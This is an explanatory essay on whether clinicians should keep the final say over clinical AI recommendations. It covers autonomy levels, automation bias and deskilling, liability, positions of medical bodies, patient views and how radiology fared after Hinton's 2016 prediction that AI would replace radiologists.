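# The clinician's final say in AI-assisted care and the fear of being replaced

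## What a final say means, and what health professionals fear

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that reads scans, suggests diagnoses, recommends drugs or answers patients' questions. Medical associations, many legislatures and most doctors hold that a human clinician should have the final say whenever such software contributes to a patient's care. Under this rule, the clinician has the power and duty to accept, change or reject an AI recommendation before it affects the patient. Supporters defend the rule mainly as a protection for patients, but they also offer it as reassurance to doctors, nurses and other staff who fear that the software will replace them.

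A hypothetical but ordinary consultation shows where that authority lies. A 58-year-old man brings his family doctor two weeks of home blood pressure readings, which average 152 over 94. By the time the doctor opens his file, software in the clinic's record system has processed the readings and suggested a diagnosis of hypertension (persistently high blood pressure) and a prescription for 5 mg of amlodipine once a day. She can send the prescription to the pharmacy with one click.

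Several people can still step in before he swallows a tablet. The clinic's managers chose to switch the software on and can switch it off. The doctor can doubt the diagnosis, or the readings themselves, since a cuff that is too small gives high figures. If she asks about other medicines, she learns that he has been taking ibuprofen every day for a bad knee. He buys it without a prescription, so it isn't in his record, and it can raise blood pressure. She might pick a different drug, or delay the prescription and measure his blood pressure again after a few weeks without ibuprofen. Either would be an override, a clinician's decision to depart from what the AI recommends. The patient can refuse the tablet, and the pharmacist can call the doctor with a question.

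The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a society for specialists in health data, calls this stage the "clinical loop". AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* define the loop by who starts the query, who interprets the output, how it appears on screen, and whether the clinician accepts, modifies or overrides it. AMIA treats the tool's design, approval and later monitoring as separate loops, and the clinician using the tool may have no part in any of them.

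### Four arrangements for one prescription

The same prescription can involve very different amounts of human control. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from PHTI, an American institute that evaluates health technology, sorts blood pressure treatment into four levels of autonomy that match the terms in common use fairly well.

Decision support is software that informs or advises a clinician, who then decides. The simplest kind plots two weeks of a patient's readings on a chart, and the doctor makes the diagnosis and chooses the drug herself.

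With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In the consultation above, the software proposes a drug and a dose, and the prescription doesn't reach the pharmacy until the doctor clicks to approve it. This is still decision support, but the doctor now starts from the software's proposal. The World Medical Association, the federation of national doctors' associations, has a stricter version, the "physician-in-the-loop" principle. WMA (2025) requires a licensed physician, not just any user, to review every AI output and keep final authority over it before it affects care.

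With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and steps in on exceptions. Suppose the man's readings are still high three months later. The software messages him to double the dose, following an algorithm the clinic approved in advance. The doctor hears of it only if a reading crosses a safety threshold or if the software escalates the case, which means passing her a case it does not settle itself.

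Autonomous clinical AI diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a clinician reviewing the individual case first. For example, the man sends his readings from his kitchen, and the software diagnoses hypertension and issues the prescription without a doctor opening the file. The term overlaps with "on the loop", because the software that doubled his dose also acted before any review. However, "on the loop" describes the supervision a system has, and an autonomous system may have a whole team watching it or nobody. AMIA uses "human-out-of-the-loop" for decisions and actions with no human review at all.

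In February 2026, PHTI placed most commercial blood pressure products at the two lower levels of autonomy and called full autonomy hypothetical. Utah's pilots move towards full autonomy by removing the doctor's review from prescribing in stages.

### The principle in writing

The World Health Organization (WHO) announced its first global report on AI in health on 28 June 2021 (WHO, 2021). The first of the report's six guiding principles was to protect human autonomy. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, reissued the guidance a year later, stating that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions" (ITU, 2022). Oversight may vary with the risk, but it should always be meaningful, and a clinician should be able to override the machine.

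The same guidance makes a large exception where compelling clinical evidence shows that a system performs a specific, well-defined task better than a human. Handing over the decision then "may be entirely justified", according to ITU, because patients can otherwise suffer avoidable illness and death with no compensating benefit. So for some tasks, the principle's founding text already makes the final say depend on whether the human or the system performs better.

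Doctors' organisations were moving the same way. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2019) had already adopted a statement on "augmented intelligence", the American Medical Association's name for AI that assists physicians and does not replace them. The American association has kept to that position. It has its own framework, and in June 2026 it adopted new policies on physician oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

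### Meaningful and nominal review

A review is meaningful if a qualified person examines the AI's output for the specific patient, with the time, information and power to change it, and nominal if the person signs the decision without examining the case. Both leave the same entry in the record, whether the doctor clicks "approve" after asking about painkillers or after only four seconds.

Clinicians need more than good intentions to review an AI tool's output meaningfully. AMIA notes that they train for years in medicine, not computing, yet hospitals expect them to judge when an algorithm has gone wrong. The association wants them to have at least a description of the data behind the tool and a statement of its uses and limits, modelled on a drug label. The WHO guidance includes a case close to the one above, in which software recommends a drug and a dose and the physician cannot tell how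 it reached them. The advice in ITU is to be frank with the patient about the software and its weaknesses from the outset. That is good advice on consent, but it does not help the physician judge the dose.

The guidance also says there is no clear rule for deciding who is right when doctor and software disagree. A doctor who ignores the software gains little from it, while one who gives way to it weakens her own authority and accountability. ITU adds that nobody can reason with an algorithm or argue it into a different answer. That last point is out of date, since a doctor can now question a chatbot at length, though the chatbot's fluent justification may not be the real reason for its recommendation.

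Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians turning from decision-makers into reviewers of AI output, and links the bias to time pressure and heavy workloads. It also describes a related problem, complacency, in which people watch a system less closely the more reliable it is, and so become more likely to miss its rare mistakes. Hospitals often buy these tools to save effort, but careful checking takes some of that effort back. In the consultation, the suggested diagnosis is plausible, so a busy doctor might not think to ask about ibuprofen.

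Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Suppose the man is not taking ibuprofen, but the doctor distrusts the software and sends him home untreated. She has used her final say, and he is worse off. The WMA argues that clinicians who cannot question or override a system may either reject a valuable tool or rely too heavily on an opaque one. We can therefore learn little about safety from counting overrides unless someone also checks how many were right.

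Deskilling, the loss of a professional's ability through reliance on a tool, happens more slowly. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) describes how it could affect pathologists who look for plasma cells in bone marrow to diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. As software takes over the routine cells, pathologists see fewer of them and may lose the skill needed to catch the software's errors. The person "nominally in the loop" then becomes a poorer check each year, even though the rules stay the same. Gitau proposes showing the system's confidence beside each answer, requiring documented confirmation, making it easy to disagree, and having institutions maintain pathologists' expertise. Most of these measures take up time that the software was supposed to save.

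The patient can lose control as well. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a system can shift a professional's attention and confidence without changing who has formal authority. Ji also argues that debates about oversight focus on the professional and neglect the person subject to the decision. A doctor's final say does not by itself give the man with high blood pressure more opportunity to question his treatment.

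### What "replacement" covers

When health workers talk about being replaced, they can mean at least five different losses, and a rule that helps with one may not help with another.

The most obvious fear is losing the job. A participant in *‘In the Midst of Every Crisis, Lies Great Opportunity’*, a study of primary care in the UK's National Health Service, reported physiotherapists' fears of "AI coming in to take our jobs". The WHO guidance treats job loss as a serious possibility, including for some kinds of doctor, but gives two reasons for reassurance: many countries are short of health workers, and administrators will not replace staff with technology where health care is a core government function. The shortage does protect jobs, but the second reason is weaker because governments also have limited budgets. ITU also describes an intermediate outcome in which platforms hire nurses and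 even doctors on demand, so the work remains but without a secure post.

Clinicians can also keep their jobs but lose the interesting part of the work. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* attributes threats to professional identity to other fields taking over a profession's core tasks, or to automation absorbing or devaluing them. Whether software frees clinicians from drudgery for harder cases and conversation, as optimists expect, depends on which tasks it takes over. In the consultation above, it made the diagnosis while the doctor did the clicking.

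Separately from being replaced, clinicians fear losing their skills. A doctor can keep her post for decades while her unaided ability fades, which matters most when the system fails. The World Medical Association (WMA) wants employers to provide simulation-based refresher training and documented back-up procedures so that clinicians can still perform essential tasks without AI.

*Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl, 2022) separates two parts of a physician's standing: recognition as an expert and the role of providing care autonomously. A clinic policy that obliges a family doctor to follow diagnostic software threatens her autonomy, even if she is the better diagnostician. A final say protects that autonomy, but it can do little to protect her expert status from software that diagnoses better than she does.

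The last fear is of being blamed for a machine's errors. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warn that the person nearest to a failure may be held legally liable for errors they had little control over. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined trusting the machine and then losing a patient to suicide: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." Employers usually pay the damages, but as *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out, a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally whoever pays. The WMA wants liability shared in proportion to each party's role, which is hard to reconcile with its insistence that final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy must always lie with the physician.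 Having the final say makes this fear worse, because it makes the doctor answerable for the decision.

### The reassurance as an argument

Participants in the UK primary care study thought clinicians would accept AI if it was clear that the software would assist their decisions and not replace them. Set out in steps, the reassurance runs:

1. A human clinician must make the final decision.
2. Health care therefore needs human clinicians.
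3. The profession is therefore safe.
4. Its members can therefore accept the tool.

The clinician's final say is a rule, and whoever made it can repeal it. Its defenders justify it as protection for patients, so evidence that patients do as well or better without it would weaken their case. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) already argues that getting the full value of AI requires moving beyond clinician approval. Nearly half of American adults have hypertension, and only one in four of those with hypertension has it under control, so participants at the institute's workshop wanted to compare autonomous software with the care people actually get, which may be none. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), by contrast, holds that the greater the potential harm, the more human oversight a tool needs.

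Step 2 follows from step 1 only if deciding requires a clinician's judgement, and under nominal review it requires only a signature. An employer who needs only signatures has less reason to pay for experience, or for the ten minutes in which a doctor might ask about a painkiller.

Step 3 follows only if health care needs as many clinicians as before. Suppose a group of clinics makes 1,200 blood pressure decisions a month at ten minutes each, or 200 hours of doctors' time. If software drafts every decision and doctors spend two minutes checking each draft, the total falls to 40 hours. A doctor still decides every case, but one doctor can now do the work of five. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose letting software act alone on a defined subset of cases and support clinicians on the rest, which could cut review time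 further. Doctors might spend the saved hours on patients who now go untreated, so fewer minutes per case need not mean fewer jobs, but giving clinicians the final say does not guarantee this. A physician-in-the-loop rule also secures a place for physicians but does much less for nurses or physiotherapists without the final say.

Even a profession with secure jobs might reasonably refuse step 4, because job security does not make the work interesting or free anyone from blame. Accepting step 4 can also weaken step 1. A doctor who trusts the reassurance and uses the tool every day gets less practice at diagnosing without it, and the less she can do alone, the harder it is to argue that her approval protects the patient.

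## The medical profession's case for keeping clinicians and patients at the centre

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, set out the profession's case in its framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It published the five-page document in August with the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), a non-profit that promotes digital health. AMA delegates had adopted a policy on autonomous tools in June, and the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, published an ethics paper at the end of the summer.

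Four arguments recur in these documents and the commentary on them. The first is that the right treatment depends on the patient's goals, so no single answer is correct. The second is that someone must be accountable for the decision. The third is that patients want a doctor to have the last word. The fourth is that tools built without clinicians and patients fit poorly into care.

### How the AMA wrote its framework

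The framework grew out of an invitation-only working session in Washington on 21 May 2026. According to DiMe's *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era* (2026), the session followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Their task, according to DiMe's agenda, was to define physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities", the duties a doctor cannot hand to software or to anyone else.

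The agenda names seventeen opening speakers, including one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Doctronic, whose software prescribes in Utah. Others came from federal agencies, health plans and clinic companies. One, Anna McCollister, appeared as a "patient expert", and nobody on the list represented a nurses' organisation. DiMe reports in *Defining the Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* that it then "extensively user-tested" the result, but gives no numbers.

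DiMe warned that the session was urgent because, without a clear definition, markets and regulators rather than the profession would decide doctors' scope of practice, the range of work they may do. Critics could object that doctors are defending their own position, and doctors' income and standing do depend on the answer. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it means the AMA's endorsement counts for little by itself, and each argument needs support from outside the profession. The software companies at the session had interests too, since a developer benefits from a rule that makes a physician responsible for what its product recommends.

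The AMA lists five enduring responsibilities:

1. Preserve trust through human connection. Doctors help patients interpret information, cope with uncertainty and reach informed decisions.
2. Demonstrate and promote clinical judgment. Doctors weigh evidence and competing risks against each patient's circumstances and goals, and they remain accountable.
3. Lead the evolution of medical practice. Doctors help determine which work should stay with them and which can safely pass to other staff, patients or technology.
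4. Steward the responsible use of technology. Doctors help define where human oversight is essential, and intervene when a tool fails an individual patient.
5. Advance the profession. Doctors train their successors and preserve the independent expertise that supervising AI requires.

The AMA adds that the objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Its framework does not require a doctor to approve every AI output. Under the third responsibility, doctors could agree to let software handle a whole category of cases alone. The AMA claims for doctors a leading part in deciding which decisions need a doctor, which is a broader role than approving each prescription.

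The framework offers less reassurance than it may seem to, though. The AMA tells a radiologist who fears losing routine scans, or a family doctor who enjoys working out a diagnosis, that the profession will keep its responsibilities while individual tasks change. It doesn't promise how many doctors will be employed to carry out those responsibilities.

### The delegates' policy and the ACP's ethics paper

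The AMA's policy-making House of Delegates had taken a firmer line at its annual meeting in Chicago. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the delegates told the association to seek laws and regulations covering autonomous and semi-autonomous AI in diagnosis, prescribing, care management and other functions. Such tools would have to work within the physician-led team and "be used at the direction of the treating physician". They would also have to protect continuity of care and have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective.

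How much the policy allows depends on the meaning of "direction". A doctor who approves each change of dose is plainly directing the software. A doctor who switches on a dosing program for all her patients and reads a monthly report might also be directing it, in which case the policy permits a human on the loop. The requirement of a treating physician is less flexible. It excludes people without a doctor, who are among those who might gain most from software that acts alone. The delegates also ordered a study of proposals to license clinical AI, an idea that Utah's pilots have made practical.

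The American College of Physicians (ACP) focused on the individual consultation. Some 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines and 17 consensus statements already existed, according to RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026), but there was little practical guidance for a single visit. The college's ethics committee reviewed the literature and wrote four positions, which its Board of Regents approved in April 2026. Under the first, AI must support the relationship between patient and physician. Under the second, doctors and trainees must recommit to the skills of caring and learn new ones for using AI. Under the third, AI should promote, not replace, the physician's independent judgment, based on the patient's needs and values. Under the fourth, physicians must work with hospitals to find and reduce algorithmic bias.

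epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) gives the college's view of autonomous AI: it should be rare, limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and always allow a clinician to be brought in. The AMA delegates made their test the doctor's direction, whereas the ACP looks mainly at the risk of the decision. A program that renews a healthy adult's hay fever tablets without a treating doctor would fail the delegates' test and might pass the college's.

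The ACP also wants doctors to spend any time AI saves on longer, better visits, rather than being expected to see more patients. This addresses the worry that one doctor with software will do the work of five. But the college does not set clinic schedules, and an employer can agree with the paper and still shorten appointments.

On 1 October the two organisations joined four other physicians' bodies, including those for surgeons and paediatricians, in a *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (ACP, 2026). The profession's leaders therefore largely agree on the principle, but their agreement is weak evidence that the principle helps patients.

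### Treatment depends on the patient's goals

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School made a careful case for keeping clinicians and patients at the centre of care in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as making diagnoses from written cases and health records. According to *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026), they distinguish diagnosis from management, which is the choice of treatments, tests and follow-up. They argue that management involves choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that this choice cannot be reduced to a correct answer.

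Suppose an 84-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. A blood thinner would cut her chance of a stroke in the next year from 6 in 100 to 2 in 100 and raise her chance of a serious bleed from 2 in 100 to 4 in 100. A formula that treats a stroke and a bleed as equally bad would favour the drug. But the same medical facts can support different choices, depending on what she fears most. If she dreads a disabling stroke above everything, she should take the drug even if the bleeding risk were somewhat higher. She can also reasonably refuse it if she watched her sister die of a bleed and would rather risk a stroke.

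Parsons and Rodman add that trials and guidelines are biased towards the kinds of people researchers have studied. Real patients often have several illnesses, or care about something the trial did not measure, so departing from the technically correct answer can be good medicine.

Patients' circumstances matter as much as their goals. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a discharge program that sends home a patient who cannot yet walk on level ground, with physiotherapy to follow there. The program read the medical record correctly but had no information that the patient lives in a building without a lift, with stairs at the entrance and up to the bedroom.

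This makes a strong case for finding out what patients want and how they live, but a weaker one for giving doctors the final say. Software can ask a patient about stairs at home and which outcome she fears more, while a doctor with ten minutes may ask neither. The case for the doctor therefore depends on her being better than software at drawing out such information and noticing when an answer doesn't fit. Researchers can test that, and the result may change as the software improves. The argument also matters less for decisions that don't depend on the patient's values, such as whether a wrist is broken.

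DiMe's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), the briefing report for the May session, offers some evidence that AI is weaker at judgment than at knowledge. Models that scored 84 to 90% on medical knowledge tests scored 45 to 69% on clinical decision-making tasks and 40 to 50% on patient safety evaluations. DiMe warns that published research lags behind the systems in use, so these figures are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

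A *JAMA* essay that appeared in the same week as the framework took the opposing view, arguing that autonomous AI may soon give better care than doctors do. Responding to it in Owens (2026), *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, doubted that "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine, which he called an art. If he is right, AI could take over much of diagnosis and doctors would still be practising medicine. But calling medicine an art gives patients no way to check whether doctors get better results than AI.

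### Someone must answer for the decision

Parsons and Rodman see the clinician's lasting role as accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for what follows. UVA Research News quotes two reasons this should matter to patients. A clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again thinks about which choices will preserve the relationship if things go badly.

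Both reasons are about incentives, which can also push doctors the wrong way. A doctor who fears a complaint may order a scan that protects her more than it helps the patient. Accountability also doesn't give doctors knowledge they lack. Janhonen and colleagues describe how doctors once irradiated the thymus glands of thousands of infants, believing that enlarged glands caused sudden death. Anatomists had based their idea of a normal gland on the bodies of poor people, in whom disease and malnutrition had shrunk it. The treatment sharply raised the risk of thyroid and breast cancer. Those doctors could be held accountable for their decisions and had reasoned about them, but they relied on an unrepresentative sample.

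Someone can also be held responsible for a result without deciding each case. Every day, hospital laboratories report potassium levels that no doctor has checked by hand. If an analyser is faulty, the laboratory, the hospital or the manufacturer may be held responsible. A law could make a developer or a hospital responsible for autonomous software in the same way, and either would have plenty to lose. A company cannot easily offer the second thing Parsons and Rodman describe, a person who knows the patient, explains what went wrong and is still there at the next appointment. Many patients don't have that now, because they see a different doctor each time.

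Parsons and Rodman write that ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome, which rules out nominal review. In one hypothetical case that DiMe wrote for the May session, a family doctor is responsible for 2,400 patients. Software sorts her messages, drafts replies and flags people who may need attention. She signs off its recommended actions but has not assessed most of the people it flags. DiMe asked participants whether this was "delegation or abdication". By Parsons and Rodman's condition, it looks like abdication for most of the flagged patients, because she has a stake in the outcome but has not reasoned about the decision.

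Janhonen and colleagues call the same problem "decision substitution". A vendor may sell a tool as decision support, but if no clinician could assess its reasoning in a realistic amount of time, the tool is making the decision. Clinicians may not notice when this happens. Their article cites a 2023 randomised crossover study in which AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy, but nearly half of the errors they made with it were associated with automation bias. The clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

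### Blame without control

If the software has in effect made the decision but the doctor is still held responsible for it, she becomes the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues warned of. Just as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine, she draws legal responsibility away from the companies and managers who built, bought and configured the software.

Doctors can end up accountable for an AI tool's errors without anyone intending it. The developer instructs clinicians to verify every output, but the hospital, which buys the tool to save time, sets a schedule that leaves little time for verifying. The purchase contract may include an indemnification clause, under which the hospital agrees to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues. When a patient is harmed, the record shows a doctor's signature. An American malpractice case then depends largely on whether the doctor met the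 standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same position. According to an essay on KevinMD (2026), a website for doctors' commentary, accountability "transfers" to the person who signs when a machine does the reasoning.

DiMe accepts much of this. Its briefing report notes that the law still places responsibility on the physician, while AI contributes to decisions "without sharing responsibility for their outcomes". It adds that many workplaces do not consistently give clinicians the time, information and authority they need to question the software.

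A doctor who disagrees with the software is in an awkward position. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst. The AI marks it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and if the AI turns out to be right, she may be liable for delaying the diagnosis.

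Experiments with the public suggest that she is right to worry. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a representative sample of 2,000 American adults acted as mock jurors. Each read one of four stories in which software recommended a treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the software recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor.

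The first result is hard to interpret because the doctor who rejected the software's advice had also departed from standard care, and jurors might punish that anyway. The second is more telling because giving standard care is normally a doctor's best defence, yet it seems to have protected the doctor less when the software had advised something else.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had more than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 73% sided with the patient if the AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. The figures for lung cancer were 79% and about 64%. The radiologist fared little better when the AI had also missed the finding than when no AI was used. In the brain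 bleed case, participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when told how often the AI raised false alarms.

These participants read short summaries and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The stories also all ended in harm, as malpractice cases do. A doctor who rightly ignores a false alarm spares her patient a biopsy, and her decision never leads to a lawsuit. The legal risk therefore falls mainly on overrides that turn out badly, which gives a cautious doctor a reason to defer to the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. This weakens the argument that her final say protects patients, because her review is useful only if she is willing to disagree with the AI.

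The AMA released a framework for clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, says it builds on the association's recent guidance for organisations that use clinical AI.

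Doctors can consistently want both the final say and shared blame if each party is liable for what it controls. A doctor would answer for ignoring an obvious warning sign, a developer for a flaw no user could have seen, and a hospital for a schedule that allows four seconds per review. But it is hard to prove afterwards which of these caused the harm, and an injured patient may have to pursue three defendants instead of one.

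### Do patients want the doctor to have the last word?

Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, held one two-hour session with 17 adult patients and family members. The participants moved through five scenarios in groups of two to four and rated their comfort with each from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | What the AI did | What the clinician did | Average comfort |
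|---|---|---|---|
| Digital scribe | Took notes during a check-up | Conducted the visit | 4.24 |
| Radiology review | Found a slipped disc that the radiologist had missed | Confirmed the finding | 4.00 |
| Decision support | Recommended HIV screening | Offered the test | 3.94 |
| Portal messages | Reviewed the patient's records and gave opinions in a chat | Took no part in the chat | 3.68 |
| Virtual human | Told the patient by video that they had diabetes | Made the diagnosis but did not attend the call | 1.68 |

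Discussing AI decision support, one participant said of diagnosis, "I think the doctor should have that final say." Others accepted AI as a tool as long as the physician stayed closely involved. Some were comfortable with AI handling routine matters, such as tests for diabetes or blood pressure.

The scores are weaker evidence about final authority than that remark suggests. In the scenario participants disliked most, a physician had made the diagnosis, and they objected to hearing it from a machine. One said they would not want to learn from an AI that they had a brain tumour. None of the five scenarios had software making a diagnosis or choosing a treatment on its own, and none offered a choice between a doctor next month and an AI today. The study is much stronger evidence for having a human present at difficult moments than for giving doctors a veto.

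The sample was also small and unusual. Foresman and colleagues recruited partly through a hospital's patient advisory council and a university network. Eleven of the 17 participants had a master's degree or higher, 13 were women, and nobody was 75 or older.

The ACP cites a larger survey in which nearly 60% of Americans expressed unease. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) describes them as uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI in their own care, while epocrates describes them as worried that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians. Neither quite amounts to wanting a doctor to make the final decision, since someone can dislike both a doctor relying on AI and a doctor overruling a better AI. People's behaviour is also mixed. DiMe notes that patients increasingly ask general-purpose AI about their symptoms before they see a doctor, and the parents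 of one participant in Foresman and colleagues' study put their doctors' notes into ChatGPT to understand them.

Even if most patients do want a doctor to decide, an argument based on what patients want gives the patient the higher authority. As Janhonen and colleagues write, "Healthcare decision making belongs to patients." In ordinary practice, the doctor decides whether to prescribe a treatment and a competent adult decides whether to accept it, so the doctor's final say over the AI still comes before the patient's decision.

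If patients had the final say, they would need to know when AI has contributed to their care and when it has disagreed with their clinician. The ACP leans towards telling patients when AI is used, and several people in the focus group wanted to know before the appointment so that they could think about it. One who discussed radiology wanted to be told if a finding had come from the AI. In another of DiMe's hypothetical cases, a radiologist dismisses a lung nodule that the AI has flagged, and a different hospital later finds early cancer. A patient with the final say should have been told about the disagreement at the time and had the chance to ask for another scan. Telling patients about disagreements would cause some needless worry and extra scans, since many flags are false alarms.

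The case for human review is less clear when a patient prefers the software. A woman who trusts an AI's advice on her blood pressure, or who cannot get an appointment for two months, may want to act on it without a doctor. Respecting her choice would mean treating human review as a right she can claim or decline. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistance that harms other people, and a patient usually cannot judge whether a medical tool is accurate. These are good reasons to restrict some drugs and test the tools, but they do not show that a doctor must approve every decision for a patient who has understood the risks and would rather act without one.

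The AMA gives patients a narrower role. In *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, the companion to its framework, it asks patients to define the outcomes and experiences that care should deliver, while physicians lead the design of new models of care. This would give doctors most of the influence over who, or what, makes the decisions.

### Tools built without clinicians and patients

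When the AMA opened its Center for Digital Health and AI in October 2025, Whyte told Medical Economics (2025) that without an understanding of clinical practice and workflow, "even the best tools will never be fully implemented". Workflow here means the order in which staff do things: who sees the patient first, when results arrive, and which screen is open at the time.

DiMe's briefing report partly supports him. Roughly 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use, and only 15 to 25% of clinical departments get beyond evaluation to routine use. The quality of the model is rarely the only cause. Tools fail when they force staff to change established routines, require manual data entry, or draw on records scattered across several systems. Developers also test many tools in conditions unlike real care. DiMe cites a review of 519 clinical AI studies in which only 5% included real patient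 data.

When a tool fits the way clinicians work, the benefit can be large. Across 26 hospitals in England's National Health Service, AI that reads brain scans for signs of stroke was associated with a doubling in the rate of thrombectomy, a procedure to remove the clot. The software had a narrow task and worked within stroke teams' existing routine. In Nairobi, clinicians helped to shape the tool they now use.

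However, a high failure rate among pilots doesn't show that they failed because clinicians were left out. Showing that would require comparing tools built with clinicians to tools built without them, which DiMe does not do. Its own account suggests that money is also a factor. According to DiMe, the health systems that succeed have dedicated teams, well-connected data and leaders willing to pay for pilots that fail, and most health systems lack that combination.

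The argument also supports giving clinicians and patients authority over how software is designed, which is different from having the final say over its recommendations. A nurse who persuades the developer to move an alert from the end of a visit to the beginning may help thousands of patients without approving any recommendations. So may a patient who points out that the discharge program has no question about stairs. Clinicians and patients could have this influence even over software that later acts without anyone's approval. A doctor could also have the final say over a tool without having been consulted about its design.

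This kind of influence takes time, and someone has to pay for it. In DiMe's third hypothetical case, a hospital's AI predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and cuts intensive care admissions by 15%. The doctors who championed it spend many hours checking the software, redesigning the workflow and training their colleagues, and they cannot bill for any of that work. The hospital also loses revenue from the drop in admissions, because it earns more when patients spend more days in intensive care.

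## Radiologists after the 2016 forecast that AI would replace them

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a well-known prediction that AI would replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, mammograms and other scans. He told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. He compared the profession to a coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026).

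Hinton's remark combined a prediction about how well software would read images with advice to stop training radiologists. Gans, an economist who was in the room, argues for judging the two separately. The advice follows from the prediction only if hospitals are allowed to use the software without a radiologist, the number of scans doesn't grow much, and radiologists do little besides read them. Hinton was on stage with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and Gans recalls no objection from either.

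Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about AI's performance has held up better than his advice to stop training radiologists. Knowable Magazine credits him with foreseeing that radiologists would work alongside software that matches or exceeds their performance. Such performance is easier to show for a narrow task, such as reading screening mammograms, than for a full report on a complicated scan.

Hinton has revised the forecast twice. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had the direction right but the speed wrong, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. In a June 2026 podcast interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called the forecast "a bad prediction". He said he had not realised that cheaper reading would lead to more scans, and had based his idea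 of a radiologist on a former student who didn't particularly like people and spent his working life interpreting images. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists helping on a few very tricky ones, but he said he did not know whether there would be more radiologists or fewer.

### The profession ten years on

Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. The radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists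 obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply to grow by another 26% over the next 30 years.

These figures show a shortage more than a boom. Growth of 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, and the college's forecast works out at less than 0.8% a year. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Pay has risen and posts have stayed empty because the work has grown faster than the number of radiologists.

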